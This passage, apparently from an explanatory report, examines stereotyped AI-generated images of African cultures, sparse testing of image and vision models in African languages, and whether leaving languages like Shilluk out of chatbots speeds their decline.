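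*Culture in Action* (2025) found similar exaggerations in pictures of Nigerians, including oversized bead necklaces and giant flags at celebrations, and *gèlè* headwraps and palm trees at meals. People wear a *gèlè* to weddings, but few would wear one to eat at home.

Reactions to such pictures vary a good deal. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, had small groups from eight countries judge 312 generated pictures of their own cultures. The Ugandan group found 60% of its pictures demeaning, while the Nigerian group found 3% demeaning. Many of the Ugandan pictures showed only villages and poor people, even when the request named Kampala, the capital.

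That doesn't mean that the models draw Nigeria more respectfully, because each group had only three or four people, and the Nigerians agreed with one another slightly less than chance would predict. The only woman in the Nigerian group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found one picture of a Nigerian demeaning, but the two men did not. The Swiss group called all of its pictures stereotypes but none of them demeaning, because they showed the pretty version of Switzerland that the country advertises to tourists. A Ugandan evaluator, by contrast, feared that the pictures of Uganda would put visitors off.

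Nearly all of these requests were in English, and tests in African languages are rarer. *SoS* (2026) compared image generators in 14 languages, and Amharic was the only African language besides Arabic. Better translation would not have helped in the Ewe surgeon example, because that request was already in English.

The evidence on models that describe pictures is less specific. Tonja and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62% of the open questions about African photos wrong in English, but that score doesn't distinguish between wrong names, so calling *waakye* (rice and beans) jollof rice counts the same as calling it risotto. Someone from Accra would find the risotto mistake much stranger, and a tourist might not notice either mistake.

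A few Ghanaian reviewers could sort the wrong answers in the Twi part of the test by whether they named another local dish, named a Western dish or were nonsense. This would need no new photos.

### Does exclusion speed a language's decline?

Some campaigners claim that languages left out of AI will die sooner and that oral knowledge will be lost with them. Chukura (2026), in *African cultures and languages deserve to be digitised*, an essay for the consultancy Africa Practice, says that almost a third of African languages are endangered and that 10% may disappear within a century. Chukura asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the history of the Shilluk, Chukura's own people in South Sudan, and got a few short paragraphs. When asked to teach some of the language, Claude could offer only a couple of verified words.

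This is good evidence that a leading chatbot knew little about the Shilluk, but not that the gap makes people stop speaking Shilluk. Chukura also mentions causes that long predate chatbots, such as elders dying and families moving to cities. Hausa is a counterexample, because it is not endangered despite having very little image-text data.

The claim is more plausible for small languages. A child who speaks Shilluk at home but does her homework with an English-speaking chatbot has one more reason to think about school in English. But radio, television and schools have pushed in the same direction for decades, so the effect of AI would be hard to isolate. A convincing study would follow children's language use for years, both in places where a tool works in the home language and in similar places where it doesn't. Good tools in African languages are too recent for such a study to have finished.

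Adding a language to AI models won't necessarily keep it alive. Languages survive when parents speak them to their children, so a Shilluk chatbot would help only if families used it. Bad data could even do harm if children learned wrong words from machine-translated captions. *The World Wide recipe* warns of a feedback loop in which model outputs shape people's idea of the world, and that idea then shapes the models.

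Claude told Chukura that much of the early Shilluk story rests on oral tradition and colonial-era anthropology, and that both have biases. A model trained on more of the existing written sources would produce a longer account, but much of it would still be the anthropologists' version. Recording elders could correct that, but it would need to happen soon. The recordings would be worth having even if no model were ever trained on them, and some families may want them made but kept away from AI companies.
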